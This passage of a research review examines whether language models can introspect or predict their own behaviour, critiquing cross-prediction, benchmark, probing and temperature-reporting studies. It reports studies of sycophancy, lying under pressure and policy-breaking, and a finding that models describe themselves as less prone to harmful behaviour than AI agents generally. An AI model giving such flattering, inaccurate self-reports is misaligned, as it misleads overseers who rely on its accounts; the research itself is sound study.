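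More training examples of this kind would probably not have helped GPT-4o predict Llama's behavior. Its accuracy hardly improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%, which is 13 percentage points below Llama's own score. GPT-4o's accuracy in the main comparison was lower, at 31.8%, and the main text doesn't explain the difference. A different outside model might have done better with the same examples.

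Binder and colleagues considered two other explanations. First, a target might follow a simple rule, such as repeating the last item of a sequence, but another capable model could learn that rule from the examples. Second, a model might have memorised facts about itself before the experiment. Against this, they point out that untrained models predict themselves poorly, with only GPT-4o slightly above the mode baseline. However, refusals also lower the untrained models' scores, which weakens this evidence.

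The advantage of self-prediction disappeared on one task, which was to predict whether a model would abandon its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. The low baseline left plenty of room for Llama to outperform GPT-4o, so low entropy doesn't explain why it didn't. A more likely reason is that models abandon their answers to questions they find difficult, and another capable model can often identify those questions.

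### The similarity objection

GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and learned from different data. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald argue that such differences could explain a model's whole advantage in predicting itself. If models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, every model will predict itself best, because it is most similar to itself. To demonstrate privileged access, a model would have to predict itself better than a nearly identical model does.

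They tested this on 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights, without any finetuning. Some of the models were near copies, such as versions of OLMo that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. Open models let researchers read off the probability of any text, so the researchers could measure a preference between two sentences directly:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

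They also asked each model which sentence was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers:

prompted preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

They presented the sentences in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any general bias toward "1". They used eight wordings of the question.

For every pair of models A and B, one study calculated how strongly A's prompted preferences (its answers) correlated with B's direct preferences (its probabilities). If A uses its own knowledge of grammar when it answers, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit a near copy's.

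On easy items, A's answers fit every model's probabilities equally well, so Song, Hu and Mahowald analysed only the 294 of 1,048 sentence pairs on which enough models disagreed. In a second experiment, models chose between two possible next words for 1,000 items from each of four kinds of text: Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

The models judged grammar well by both methods, so they evidently understood the question. But their prompted and direct preferences correlated only weakly, never above 0.25, even within the same model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of near copies or other models in its family. The correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was only 0.03 lower.

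The researchers also ran a regression that controlled for similarity, measured as the correlation between two models' direct preferences. The fit between A's answers and B's probabilities rose by 0.10 as similarity went from 0 to 1. Pairs of different models, whether unrelated or from the same family, were 0.05 higher than the trend for self-pairs would predict. If models had privileged access to themselves, the self-pairs should have been higher. The word experiment gave the same pattern for all four kinds of text, and an analysis of only the large models found no self-advantage either.

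This regression is flawed because even a perfectly introspective model would fail it. If A's prompted preferences were identical to its direct ones, their correlation with B's direct preferences would equal the similarity between A and B. All pairs would lie on one straight line, with self-pairs at the top, and being the same model would add nothing beyond similarity. But that line would have a slope of 1, and the measured slope was 0.10. The conclusion that these models did not introspect still holds, mainly because their answers matched their own probabilities so poorly.

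For the same reason, the study doesn't show that similarity caused the 17-point gap between Llama and GPT-4o. It found almost no self-advantage that similarity could explain. Its questions were also about English (which sentence is better), whereas self-prediction tests ask what the model itself would write. Song, Hu and Mahowald suggest that the earlier result may differ because those models had been finetuned to predict themselves, and because the only control for similarity was giving both predictors the same finetuning data.

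Lindsey accepts parts of both positions. He concludes from the two studies that models model themselves better than they model others, because each has privileged access to its own learned abstractions. He thinks neither result requires a model to be explicitly aware of its own processing. On this reading, similarity partly explains the advantage, since similar models have learned similar abstractions. But privileged access then becomes a matter of degree, because a near copy would share most of it and an exact copy would share all of it.

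The fair choice of outside predictor depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how Llama will behave may get better predictions from Llama than from GPT-4o, and needn't care whether this is because the predictor is similar to the model it predicts. But the reason is important for the claim that Llama has information about itself that no outsider could have.

### Peer comparisons in Introspect-Bench

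Naphade and colleagues tested self-prediction without finetuning on a set of four tasks called Introspect-Bench, with 796 items in total:

- Predict the word at a given position in one's own response.
- Predict one's choice in an ethical dilemma after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed enough.
- Read one's own response and identify which of several similarly worded prompts produced it.
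- Give ten clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the same model then has to guess.

Only the first two are self-prediction in the sense used so far. The other two work backward from an output to what caused it.

Naphade and colleagues measured how well each model predicted its own behaviour and how well other models predicted it. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). They conclude that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, but most of the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, were no longer at the frontier when the paper appeared in 2026.

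The average may hide large differences between tasks. The guessing game leaves almost no room for a gap, because every model scored above 90%. The caption of the paper's score table doesn't explain the row labelled "Self Introspection". If this row is the models' average score on themselves and the other rows show how each model did as a predictor, self-prediction beat the average predictor by about 2 points on words and 6 on dilemmas, but lost by about 4 points on identifying prompts and 1 on clues. The advantage would be limited to the two tasks that involve predicting one's own output.

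Naphade and colleagues checked that different models respond differently. For each task, they measured the similarity in meaning between the two closest responses from different models. The average ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 across tasks. This check helps detect answers that every model would give, although the average of 0.94 for the dilemmas is not especially low. It does not measure how much one model's answers vary. The paper reports no mode baseline, no entropy matching and no control for similarity between models.

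The outside predictors had not studied the target model. If they had, the missing entropy controls would matter less, because each comparison has a single target. Suppose a model begins 40% of its responses with "In", while the other models usually begin theirs with "The". If the same tendency leads it to guess "In" every time, it scores 40% and beats the other models without predicting any particular response. An outside predictor that had seen twenty of its responses could do equally well.

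The wording of the questions may have widened the gap. The prompts printed in the paper ask for the word "you will output" or refer to text that "I generated". If the outside models received the same prompts, they were predicting their own behaviour, but the researchers scored their answers against another model's. Binder and colleagues used similar wording but gave their outside models thousands of examples to learn from.

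Qwen3 235B predicted its own outputs much less accurately than the other models predicted theirs, but still more accurately than the other models predicted Qwen's. Naphade and colleagues suggest that Qwen's outputs may be more erratic. Running each prompt several times would have shown whether its within-prompt entropy was higher.

### A model compared with AI assistants in general

A model's predictions about itself can also be compared with its predictions about AI assistants in general, instead of with another model's predictions. Blandfort and Pawar asked models the same questions about themselves and about "capable AI agents in general". A model's claim that it would rarely give in to a user's pressure may be true only because AI assistants rarely do. The claim is informative about that particular model only if it predicts the model's behavior more accurately than the model's answer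 about assistants in general.

The targets here were tendencies rather than single responses. In the sycophancy test, for example, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each exam subject, and asked models to predict those rates. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A constant guess scores 0, so a model can't do well just by knowing that a behaviour is common or rare. The researchers used nine tests, covering topics such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules, with twelve model versions from six companies.

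| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes AI assistants in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model describes itself after reading the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model describes AI agents in general after reading the same items | 0.28 |
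| Other models describe themselves after reading the same items (average of their answers) | 0.35 |
| Measured behaviour of other models (average) | 0.53 |

Asking the model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, whether or not it had read the items. Other models' descriptions of themselves, averaged together, predicted its behaviour better than its own description did. This last comparison is somewhat unfair because averaging cancels out some of the errors in individual answers. But Blandfort and Pawar also compared single models. A model's predictions about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models, a self-specific difference of only 0.02.

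Perhaps there was little about each model to know. To check this, they estimated how much of the measurable variation in behaviour was specific to one model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given measurement noise. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be 1 − (0.6/0.9)² ≈ 0.56. This share is an upper bound on what self-knowledge could add, and it depends on which models are in the average.

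The estimates ranged from about 0.04 to about 0.97. The lowest was for accuracy on exam subjects, where self-knowledge could add almost nothing because models mostly do poorly on the same subjects. The highest was for a test in which a model plays an airline's customer-service agent and users press it to break company policy. Models differed greatly in which requests they gave in to, so self-knowledge could have added a lot.

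This airline test gives no sign of self-knowledge, but it could easily have missed a modest amount. Models that read the items predicted themselves slightly better than they predicted agents in general, with correlations of 0.11 and −0.09, but other models' descriptions of themselves reached 0.24. Each correlation was based on only seven conditions. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, so they had to predict how it would develop.

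A more sensitive analysis tested whether self-predictions add predictive information beyond the average behaviour of other models. Descriptions based only on the situation added nothing detectable. Predictions based on the exact items added a correlation of 0.12, mostly in the tests of discrimination and sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar don't count this as proof of self-knowledge, because a model could also gain this advantage by reading the items differently from the other models.

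Larger models were not measurably better at describing themselves. On the four tests that allowed the comparison, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro described themselves only 0.02 more accurately than six smaller models did (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a moderate improvement remains possible. With the exact items, the frontier models averaged 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32, but the frontier models predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Any gain was therefore probably a better understanding of AI assistants in general.

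The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for agents in general, by 0.15 when they had only a description and 0.09 when they had the items. Asking about agents in general was therefore at least as accurate and produced less flattering answers.

Both this study and the first cross-prediction experiments test whether a target model predicts its own behaviour better than outsiders do, but their outsiders have different information. GPT-4o had to learn about Llama from a limited set of finetuning examples. Blandfort and Pawar instead use the average measured behaviour of other models, which they consider a stronger comparison. This average captures what models have in common but nothing peculiar to the target, so a model could have real self-knowledge and still predict its own behaviour worse than the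 average does. They therefore base their conclusion on the matched questions and use the average mainly to estimate how much is left to know about the target beyond what it shares with other models.

### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) looked for privileged information inside models without asking the models about themselves. As a model reads a question, each layer of the network passes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, to the next. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's hidden states whether that model would answer the question correctly. They trained a second probe to predict the same model's success from another model's hidden states. If the first probe did better, the model's own states contained information that the other model's states lacked.

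The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. The score was the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen question the model gets right above a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. A probe that ranks questions at random scores 0.5 on average, however often the model is right.

On the full sets of questions, a model's own states had no reliable advantage over outside sources in predicting that model. Gemma's states had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models. This suggests that Gemma's states are more informative in general.

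The models agreed so often that any advantage from using a model's own states would have been hard to see. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. When Gemma is about to answer correctly, Llama probably will too, so a probe can predict Llama's success from information in Gemma's states about Gemma's own success.

Ashuach and colleagues kept the same probes but scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes of the model's own states now did better than outside probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was modest, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. It was absent in the early layers and grew towards the later ones. On mathematics, the model's own states still gave no advantage, and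 outside probes usually did better on one of the two datasets. When they added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, the advantage remained significant for all four models on two of the factual datasets, but for only one model on the third.

Scoring only the questions where exactly one model is right may exaggerate the gap. The outside probe treats signs of Gemma's success as signs of Llama's. On these questions, the probe loses that shortcut and is also pushed toward wrong predictions, so part of the gap may come from Gemma's information about itself. The result still indicates that hidden states carry some model-specific information about success on factual questions, but it doesn't isolate how much information each model has about itself.

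A probe's success also doesn't show that the model can *report* this information. The probe has direct access to the hidden states and a training set of correct labels, whereas a model answering a question about itself has to find the information and put it into words.

### How far the tasks explain the different results

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what determines the right answer. Outside predictors do well when it depends mostly on the question, as with mathematics problems, difficult exam subjects and perhaps responses to being asked "Are you sure?". The target model has an advantage when the answer depends on its own particularities, such as which facts it remembers or how it continues an arbitrary list of countries.

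This can't be the whole explanation. In the airline test, almost all the measurable variation was specific to each model, yet models predicted their own behavior no better than other models' self-descriptions did. Song, Hu and Mahowald also found no self-advantage on random strings of words, even though such strings have no correct continuation.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest another difference that would explain the airline result. When a model reads the list of countries, it computes its next word in one forward pass, and finetuning can teach it to report a property of that word. But no single pass contains the rate at which the model breaks company policy across many conversations. It would have to have learned that rate as a fact about itself, and ordinary training does little to teach it this. This explanation fits their finetuning experiments, in which training on single prompts improved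 predictions about single prompts but not about general tendencies. It may also explain why hidden states predict success on factual questions, if the model has already begun to retrieve the answer while reading. It doesn't explain the result for random strings, because a single pass is enough to compute the probability of the next word.

Training may account for that case. The grammar and word experiments and Blandfort and Pawar's main comparisons used no finetuning, and in the original self-prediction tests, models barely beat the mode baseline before they were finetuned. A model may compute the relevant information but not use it to answer questions until finetuning teaches it to. The only positive result from the models' own predictions without finetuning comes from Introspect-Bench, where the outside predictors had never seen the target's behaviour.

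The results are therefore compatible with a trained model being able to predict simple features of its response to a single prompt better than quite different models can. It is still unknown whether it could also predict these features better than a similar model, because neither study trained a near copy of the target as an outside predictor. Binder and colleagues trained only less similar models, and Song, Hu and Mahowald used near copies without training them.

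An experiment could combine the two. Researchers would take two versions of OLMo that differ only in their random starting point, finetune both on the answers of one version (the target), and test both on prompts where the two versions respond differently. On those prompts, a near copy that simply worked out its own response would usually be wrong about the target. If the near copy still predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself, the target would have no advantage over a close relative. If the target did clearly better, it would be using something the near copy lacks despite having the same examples, though that might just be the target's own response to the prompt, reached by self-simulation.

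## Asking models about their own probabilities and randomness

The predictions discussed so far are about a model's most likely answer. Researchers can also test whether a model can predict the probability of each of its possible answers.

### Predicting a spread of answers

Binder and colleagues ran about 1,000 held-out prompts 20 times each at temperature 1, and asked each matching hypothetical question 20 times. In the earlier animal example, where 70% of the outputs have "a" as their second character, a well-calibrated model would predict "a" about 14 times out of 20.

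They measure the errors with the mean absolute deviation (MAD), which they calculate in four steps:

1. For each prompt, find the share of outputs that have each property, such as 70% for "a" and 30% for "e".
2. Sort the shares from all the prompts into bins, so that shares of around 70% end up together.
3. In each bin, compare the average share in the outputs with the average share in the predictions.
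4. Average the absolute differences over the bins.

With K bins, average output shares oₖ and average predicted shares hₖ,

MAD = (1/K) Σ |oₖ − hₖ|

Before self-prediction training, Llama 70B's predictions of the second character on lists of animals had a deviation of 23.0 percentage points. Training reduced this to 8.7, while a cross-trained predictor still had a deviation of 21.3. The paper does not make clear whether that predictor was GPT-4o predicting Llama or Llama predicting GPT-4o. If it was Llama predicting GPT-4o, the two scores would have different targets, whose entropies may differ.

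The low deviation is informative because the training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt. A model that learned these examples perfectly would predict "a" every time in the example above, and would be 30 points off. Training never rewarded predicting "e" 30% of the time, yet the trained models' predictions also fitted the second and third most likely properties.

A predictor can also arrive at graded probabilities by being uncertain which answer is most likely. If it is uncertain between "cat" and "bear", it will split its guesses between them, and it will probably be most uncertain on prompts where the target's top answers are almost equally likely. This would produce some calibration without any access to the target's probabilities. But the cross-trained predictor learned from the same kind of examples and should have benefited in the same way, and it hardly did.

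The target's entropy affects this score, as it does accuracy. The earlier target answers "even" 60% of the time on half the prompts and 90% on the rest. A predictor that always gives "even" a probability of 75% is perfectly calibrated by the usual standard for forecasts, since "even" comes up 75% of the time overall. Binder and colleagues sort by the target's probabilities instead of the predictor's, so they would find a deviation of 15 points. Their test is stricter, but it becomes easy when the target is nearly certain. If the target answered "even" on 97% of runs for half the prompts and 99% for the rest, a constant prediction of 98% would be off by at most 1 point, even though it still wouldn't distinguish between prompts.

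If a target is certain of its answer to each prompt but the answers differ between prompts, the deviation mostly measures accuracy. For example, if the answers are "even" or "odd" and the predictor is also always certain, the deviation is 40 points when the predictor is right 60% of the time and 20 points when it is right 80% of the time. Training could therefore halve the deviation without teaching the model anything about its spread of answers. Binder and colleagues compare untrained, self-trained and cross-trained models, but they don't include a fixed predictor based only on how often the target gives each answer overall. Adding one would show how much of Llama's improvement depended on information about particular prompts.

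Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose the target's second character is "a" 70% of the time on each of ten prompts, and a predictor is certain of "a" on seven of them and certain of "e" on the other three. Its average for "a" is 70%, so its deviation is zero, although it is off by 30 points on seven prompts and 70 points on three. Log scoring would penalise these errors because it scores each prompt separately.

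Sampling noise has the opposite effect. If a target is equally likely to give either of two answers, a given answer will still make up at least 65% of 20 samples on about 13% of prompts. Those prompts go into the higher bins, but even a perfect predictor would average only 50% on them. So some of Llama's 8.7 may be error that no predictor could avoid.

The result holds for several properties in GPT-4o but is less consistent in Llama. Self-prediction training gave Llama a clear calibration advantage for the first word and the second character, but not for ethical stance or for whether its answer was among given options.

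The calibration in this test appears only when researchers collect 20 one-letter answers and count them, because no single prediction states a probability. *SelfReflect* (2025) tests whether models can describe their uncertainty by summarising all the answers they consider possible and how likely each is. It measures how far the summary is from the model's actual distribution of answers, and finds that current models cannot summarise that distribution accurately, even when they reason first or have been finetuned for the task. The two results are compatible because a model's guesses can vary in the right proportions even if the model cannot describe those proportions.

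### Reporting the sampling temperature

The spread of a model's outputs also depends on the temperature, which the user sets. Comșa and Shanahan chose temperature for their example of minimal introspection partly because people have no such setting, so a model can't copy what people write about themselves. The setting can also change with every conversation, so a model can't have memorised its value.

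The researchers chose Gemini 1.0 Pro because its outputs varied more with temperature than those of the newer 1.5 Pro, and they tested it at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. When asked directly about its sampling temperature, the model usually denied having one and sometimes confused it with body temperature. When told that it had one and asked whether it was high or low, it correctly answered "relatively low" at 0.5 but rambled without answering at 1.5. In the paper's examples, it was right at both temperatures only with the elephant prompt, which had it judge a sentence it had written.

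Temperature acts outside the network, when the sampling program picks each token, so a model can estimate its temperature only from text it has already written.

Song and colleagues suspected that models were judging their temperature from the style of the sentence they had written. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence. They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Every model almost always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual temperature. Three of the four also answered "high" more often after writing about the fictional creatures than about elephants.

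For their second experiment, they kept the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 and below or 1.5 and above, and compared three kinds of judgement:

- Self-reflection: the model writes the sentence and judges its own temperature in the same response.
- Within-model prediction: the same model reads the sentence and the type of prompt in a new conversation.
- Across-model prediction: a different model reads the same information.

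The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart and describes them as no better than random guessing, which would be about 50% accurate because there are six temperature settings on each side. Self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction. When models read sentences in a new conversation, they judged their own no more accurately than those of other models.

Neither the model nor the outside model could identify the temperature better than chance. This is a serious problem for the claim that models can report their temperature, but it is weaker evidence about privileged access. If the outside model had been right 80% of the time and the model itself had done no better, we could conclude that the text contained the information and that the model had no extra information. Later summaries don't make this difference clear. Aoki and colleagues write that an outside model can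 infer the temperature from the same text, but accuracies at chance level don't support that claim.

The comparison also put self-reflection at a disadvantage. The outside judges ran at temperature 0, but a model that wrote its sentence at a temperature of 1.5 or more also judged it at that temperature, so some of its answers may have been random errors. One short sentence is also little evidence of temperature, particularly if newer models write much the same sentence at any temperature.

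In principle, a model could estimate its temperature better than a reader who judges style. The surprise of a token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. At temperature 1, the average surprise equals the entropy, which is 1.30 bits in the animal example. At temperature 0.5, the program picks "cat" more often and the average falls to 0.99 bits. At temperature 2, it rises to 1.57 bits. A model could therefore estimate its temperature by comparing the surprise of its own tokens with the entropy of its probabilities, and the estimate would improve as the text got longer. A crazy sentence need not distort the estimate, because the model may give odd words a high probability when the prompt asks for them.

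A different model has different probabilities, so it would make this estimate less accurately. Within-model prediction should therefore have been more accurate than across-model prediction, but Song and colleagues found no sign of that. The models they tested either did not make this comparison or could not use it in their answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts the experiment among the negative results for privileged access. But the temperature is a setting of the program that runs the model, so a model's failure to report it is weak evidence about whether the model can report probabilities that its own network computes.

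### Two games that avoid self-reports

A model's statements about its confidence may only imitate what people write. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore borrowed a method from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure. He tested 17 models on hard science questions and obscure factual ones, in multiple-choice and short-answer form. He first recorded each model's normal answers as a baseline.

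In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's correct answers by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate. It first receives the teammate's results on 50 questions, which it can use to estimate the teammate's accuracy. If it can detect its own uncertainty, it should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

It could also delegate questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly two things are related after removing what a third can explain. For a decision d, the model's entropy e and a single difficulty cue c, the formula is

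r(d,e | c) = (r(d,e) − r(d,c) × r(e,c)) / √((1 − r(d,c)²)(1 − r(e,c)²))

If decisions correlate at 0.5 with entropy, and both correlate at 0.6 with the cue, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64 ≈ 0.22, so the cue accounts for more than half of the apparent relationship. Ackerman controlled for several cues at once, including topic, question length and human ratings of difficulty. For models that return token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

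After these controls, the partial correlation between a model's decision and whether it had answered correctly at baseline was at most 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. The correlation with baseline entropy, calculated only for multiple-choice questions, reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Entropy is the better measure here because a model can be confident and wrong, and answering is then a reasonable use of the information it has. A correlation of 0.5 still accounts for only a quarter of the variance left after the controls.

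Surface cues often predicted the decisions at least as well as entropy did, and models sometimes used them badly. Several models were more likely to delegate questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher team score than the better of the two players would have had alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

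Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. In most cases, their stated confidence followed their entropy less closely than their decisions in the game did, and depended more on how hard the question looked. This fits the contrast between calibrated guesses and poor verbal summaries, and suggests that asking for a number may lead researchers to underestimate how well a model can use its uncertainty.

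Models did worse at this game in thinking mode, where they reason before answering, because they were nearly certain of almost every answer and their entropy varied too little to correlate well with anything. Low entropy therefore lowers the score here, unlike on a raw self-prediction test, and a model with a low correlation may still be able to sense its own confidence.

The controls don't include how difficult each question is for other models. Models tend to get the same factual questions right, so a model could delegate well using general information about which questions are hard for language models. Its own entropy would also be high on those questions, so it would still predict the model's decisions. Adding other models' baseline entropy to the controls would test this explanation.

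The Second Chance Game is closer to self-prediction. Ackerman showed a model a question from the baseline test and told it that its earlier answer, which it could not see, was wrong and that it should choose a different one. A model that can anticipate its usual answer can avoid it. Because any change in the prompt can alter an answer, he also ran a neutral version with the message "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." The score is

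lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

A model that changes its answer on 55% of questions in the game and 25% in the neutral version has a lift of 30/75, or 0.4. By this measure, the best models in the study changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

Ackerman considered other ways a model could raise its change rate. If it picked at random, it would do no better than chance on questions it had first got wrong. If it picked implausible options, it would not favour its second choice from the baseline. If it made its answers noisier, their entropy would rise. On both sets of multiple-choice questions, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini raised their change rate in a way that none of these strategies explained. They had no finetuning for the task, whereas Binder and colleagues' models needed thousands of examples to predict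 themselves well.

Every model Ackerman examined was more likely to change its answer when its baseline entropy was higher. This fits poorly with the idea that models simulate their answer and then avoid it. A person who does this should find it easiest when the first answer is obvious, and should fail only when unsure what that answer was. Ackerman concludes that if the models are simulating themselves, they do it differently from people.

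Partial suppression of the usual answer could explain this. Suppose the instruction to choose differently halves the weight of the model's preferred option. If the original probabilities were 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, the first option's weight drops to 20 and the second option becomes the most likely. If they were 90%, 4%, 3% and 3%, the first option's weight drops to 45 and it remains the most likely. The model would have identified its usual answer in both cases but changed it only in the first. A model with low entropy would then get a low lift because its answers are hard to change, so comparisons of lift between models should account for their entropy.

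The game also doesn't compare the model with an outside predictor. A model told that its answer was wrong might avoid the option that would tempt most test-takers, without predicting its own behavior. If a second model, told that the first model's answer was wrong, avoided that answer just as often, the lift would not require privileged access.

### Entropy inside the network

The games suggest that some models can act on a signal related to their own uncertainty. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for such a signal inside the network. They started from the fact that large chat models have lower entropy on their own text. In Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 nats per token (0.03 bits) on its own chat responses, compared with 1.74 nats (2.5 bits) on ordinary web pages. Those texts differ in more than authorship, so in a fairer comparison, five models read answers to the same 20 questions. Each model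 had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama showed almost no such difference.

They then grouped Llama's hidden states at layer 21 of 80 by the entropy of the next token and averaged each group. The averages formed a curve, with groups of similar entropy next to each other. One can therefore estimate from the hidden states how uncertain the model is about its next token. They found a similar curve for the surprise of the token just read, which is one of the two quantities the model would need to work out its temperature.

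To find out whether the network uses this information, they pushed the hidden states along each curve and measured the output. Moving toward states associated with higher surprise made the output more varied. Moving along the entropy curve had almost no effect, changing entropy in chat by only 0.04 over a range of 0.93 nats. The hidden states carry information about entropy, but this particular signal does not control it.

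A model could still use the signal for a report, just as a pressure gauge's needle can be read even though it doesn't affect the pressure. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test this, because they did not ask the model to state its entropy. They instead studied a self-report in which the model judges whether researchers had written the beginning of its response. For example, they might ask it to think of a food, start its answer with "Haggis is", and let it continue before giving a verdict. For five topics, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone had written the opening.

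They then replaced what the network had stored about the question with what it would have stored for a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. Applying only the part of this change along the entropy and surprise directions left the verdict the same, while applying the rest had the full effect. The model was evidently comparing the text with the topic it had intended to write about. Its verdict did not depend on its surprise at its own text, although that signal was usable.

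A model may therefore have accurate information about its uncertainty but not use it to answer questions about that uncertainty. Researchers have begun to ask models for the numbers directly. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) includes questions about the probability a model gave to the token that followed "cat", and about its entropy in bits at that point. Researchers who run the model themselves can check such answers exactly, but they again need a baseline. On Llama's own chat responses, where the median entropy is 0.03 bits, a model that always answered "0 bits" would usually be close.

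Such a test could use the entropy curve because shifting a model's hidden states along it has little effect on the output. Researchers could ask the model for its entropy, shift its hidden states along the curve, and ask again. If the reported number changed while the true entropy stayed nearly the same, the report would depend on the internal signal. If the number didn't change, even an accurate report would have to come from something else, perhaps how predictable the text looks.

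## What an accurate self-prediction shows about internal access

When a model predicts itself well after a correction for entropy, and better than outside predictors trained on its behaviour, the score alone doesn't show which of at least three methods it used. The model could compute its answer internally and read the requested property off it, which is self-simulation. It could apply a stored description of itself, such as "I usually choose the cautious option", to the prompt. Or it could use cues in the prompt that the outside predictors could also have used but happened to miss.

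### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues illustrate self-simulation with the prompt "Near the summits of Mount". When a model has to give the second character of its completion, one layer might compute "Fuji", and a later layer might then work out that the second character is "u". Both steps would happen in one forward pass, so "Fuji" would never appear in the text. Binder and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not look inside a model to test it.

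The hypothesis fits several of their results. If it is right, a model should predict its first word well, later words less well and whole stories badly. The first step also produces probabilities for many words, which would explain why the trained models' guesses partly followed their second and third choices. If finetuning changes the first step, the prediction should change with it, as GPT-4o's predictions did. Doing two steps silently is also harder than doing one, which may be why GPT-3.5 did poorly.

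A more direct test would change the first step. Researchers could replace the network's internal representation of "Fuji" with its representation of "Everest". If the answer changed from "u" to "v", the model would be getting the letter from a simulated response. Binder and colleagues suggest studying the mechanism in open models such as Llama 70B.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) argues instead that language models cannot run themselves internally and have to estimate what they would do. It reports that larger or more capable models are often no better at estimating this. The objection is sound for long responses but weaker when the model only has to predict its first word. Even then, the simulation is probably approximate, because the model has to reach "Fuji" early enough to leave some layers for finding the letter.

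Researchers also use the term differently. Naphade and colleagues forbid chain of thought so that models cannot "self-simulate", but a model that does well on their test may still be simulating its response internally.

Whether silent simulation counts as introspection depends on the definition. It meets Binder and colleagues' definition if no outsider with the same training data can do it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, call it a "very specific and limited kind of introspection", because it tells us only what a model will output, not why.

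Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but it need not meet their second condition, second-order computation, which requires a model to represent its own states. They compare models to computer programs, which all use the values in their memory, though only some can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A model that computes "Fuji" and extracts "u" may only be using a value. A model also uses its hidden states when it classifies a film review as positive, and we don't call that introspection.

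The accuracy of a model's self-reports cannot settle whether the model has a representation of itself. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. The rule's reports could be highly reliable even though it has no representation of itself. Settling the question requires evidence about how the network produces the report.

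### Cues in the prompt

Singh and colleagues also found that some tests of introspection do not require privileged access. In one such test, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model reads short sentences describing actions, such as telling a baby that one loves or hates her. The researchers compute a number from the model's hidden states for each sentence and use it to sort the sentences into two classes. The model then sees some sentences labelled by class and has to label new ones. Because the labels come from the model's hidden states, Ji-An and colleagues took success as evidence that the model can monitor those states.

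Some of the labels came from a classifier that had learned to detect ethical violations in the hidden states, so a model could get them right by judging the action. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The new classes still depended on the hidden states but no longer on the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy dropped almost to that of always choosing the more common class. This shows that the earlier success needn't have involved internal access, though it doesn't prove that the model lacked such access, because an arbitrary class may be hard to learn from examples.

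Other labels came from the direction in which the hidden states varied most. To predict these labels, Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe on only the average input embedding of each sentence. Input embeddings represent each token before any layer has processed it, so the vector for "hated" is the same in every sentence. Given as many labelled examples as the model, the probe predicted the labels as well as the model or better.

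They found the same with a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models choose one of three labels to predict how strongly they will hold to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a text contradicts it. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time, while a probe given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% to 57% of the time. This comparison is less even, because the models had 30 examples and the probe could learn from up to 450.

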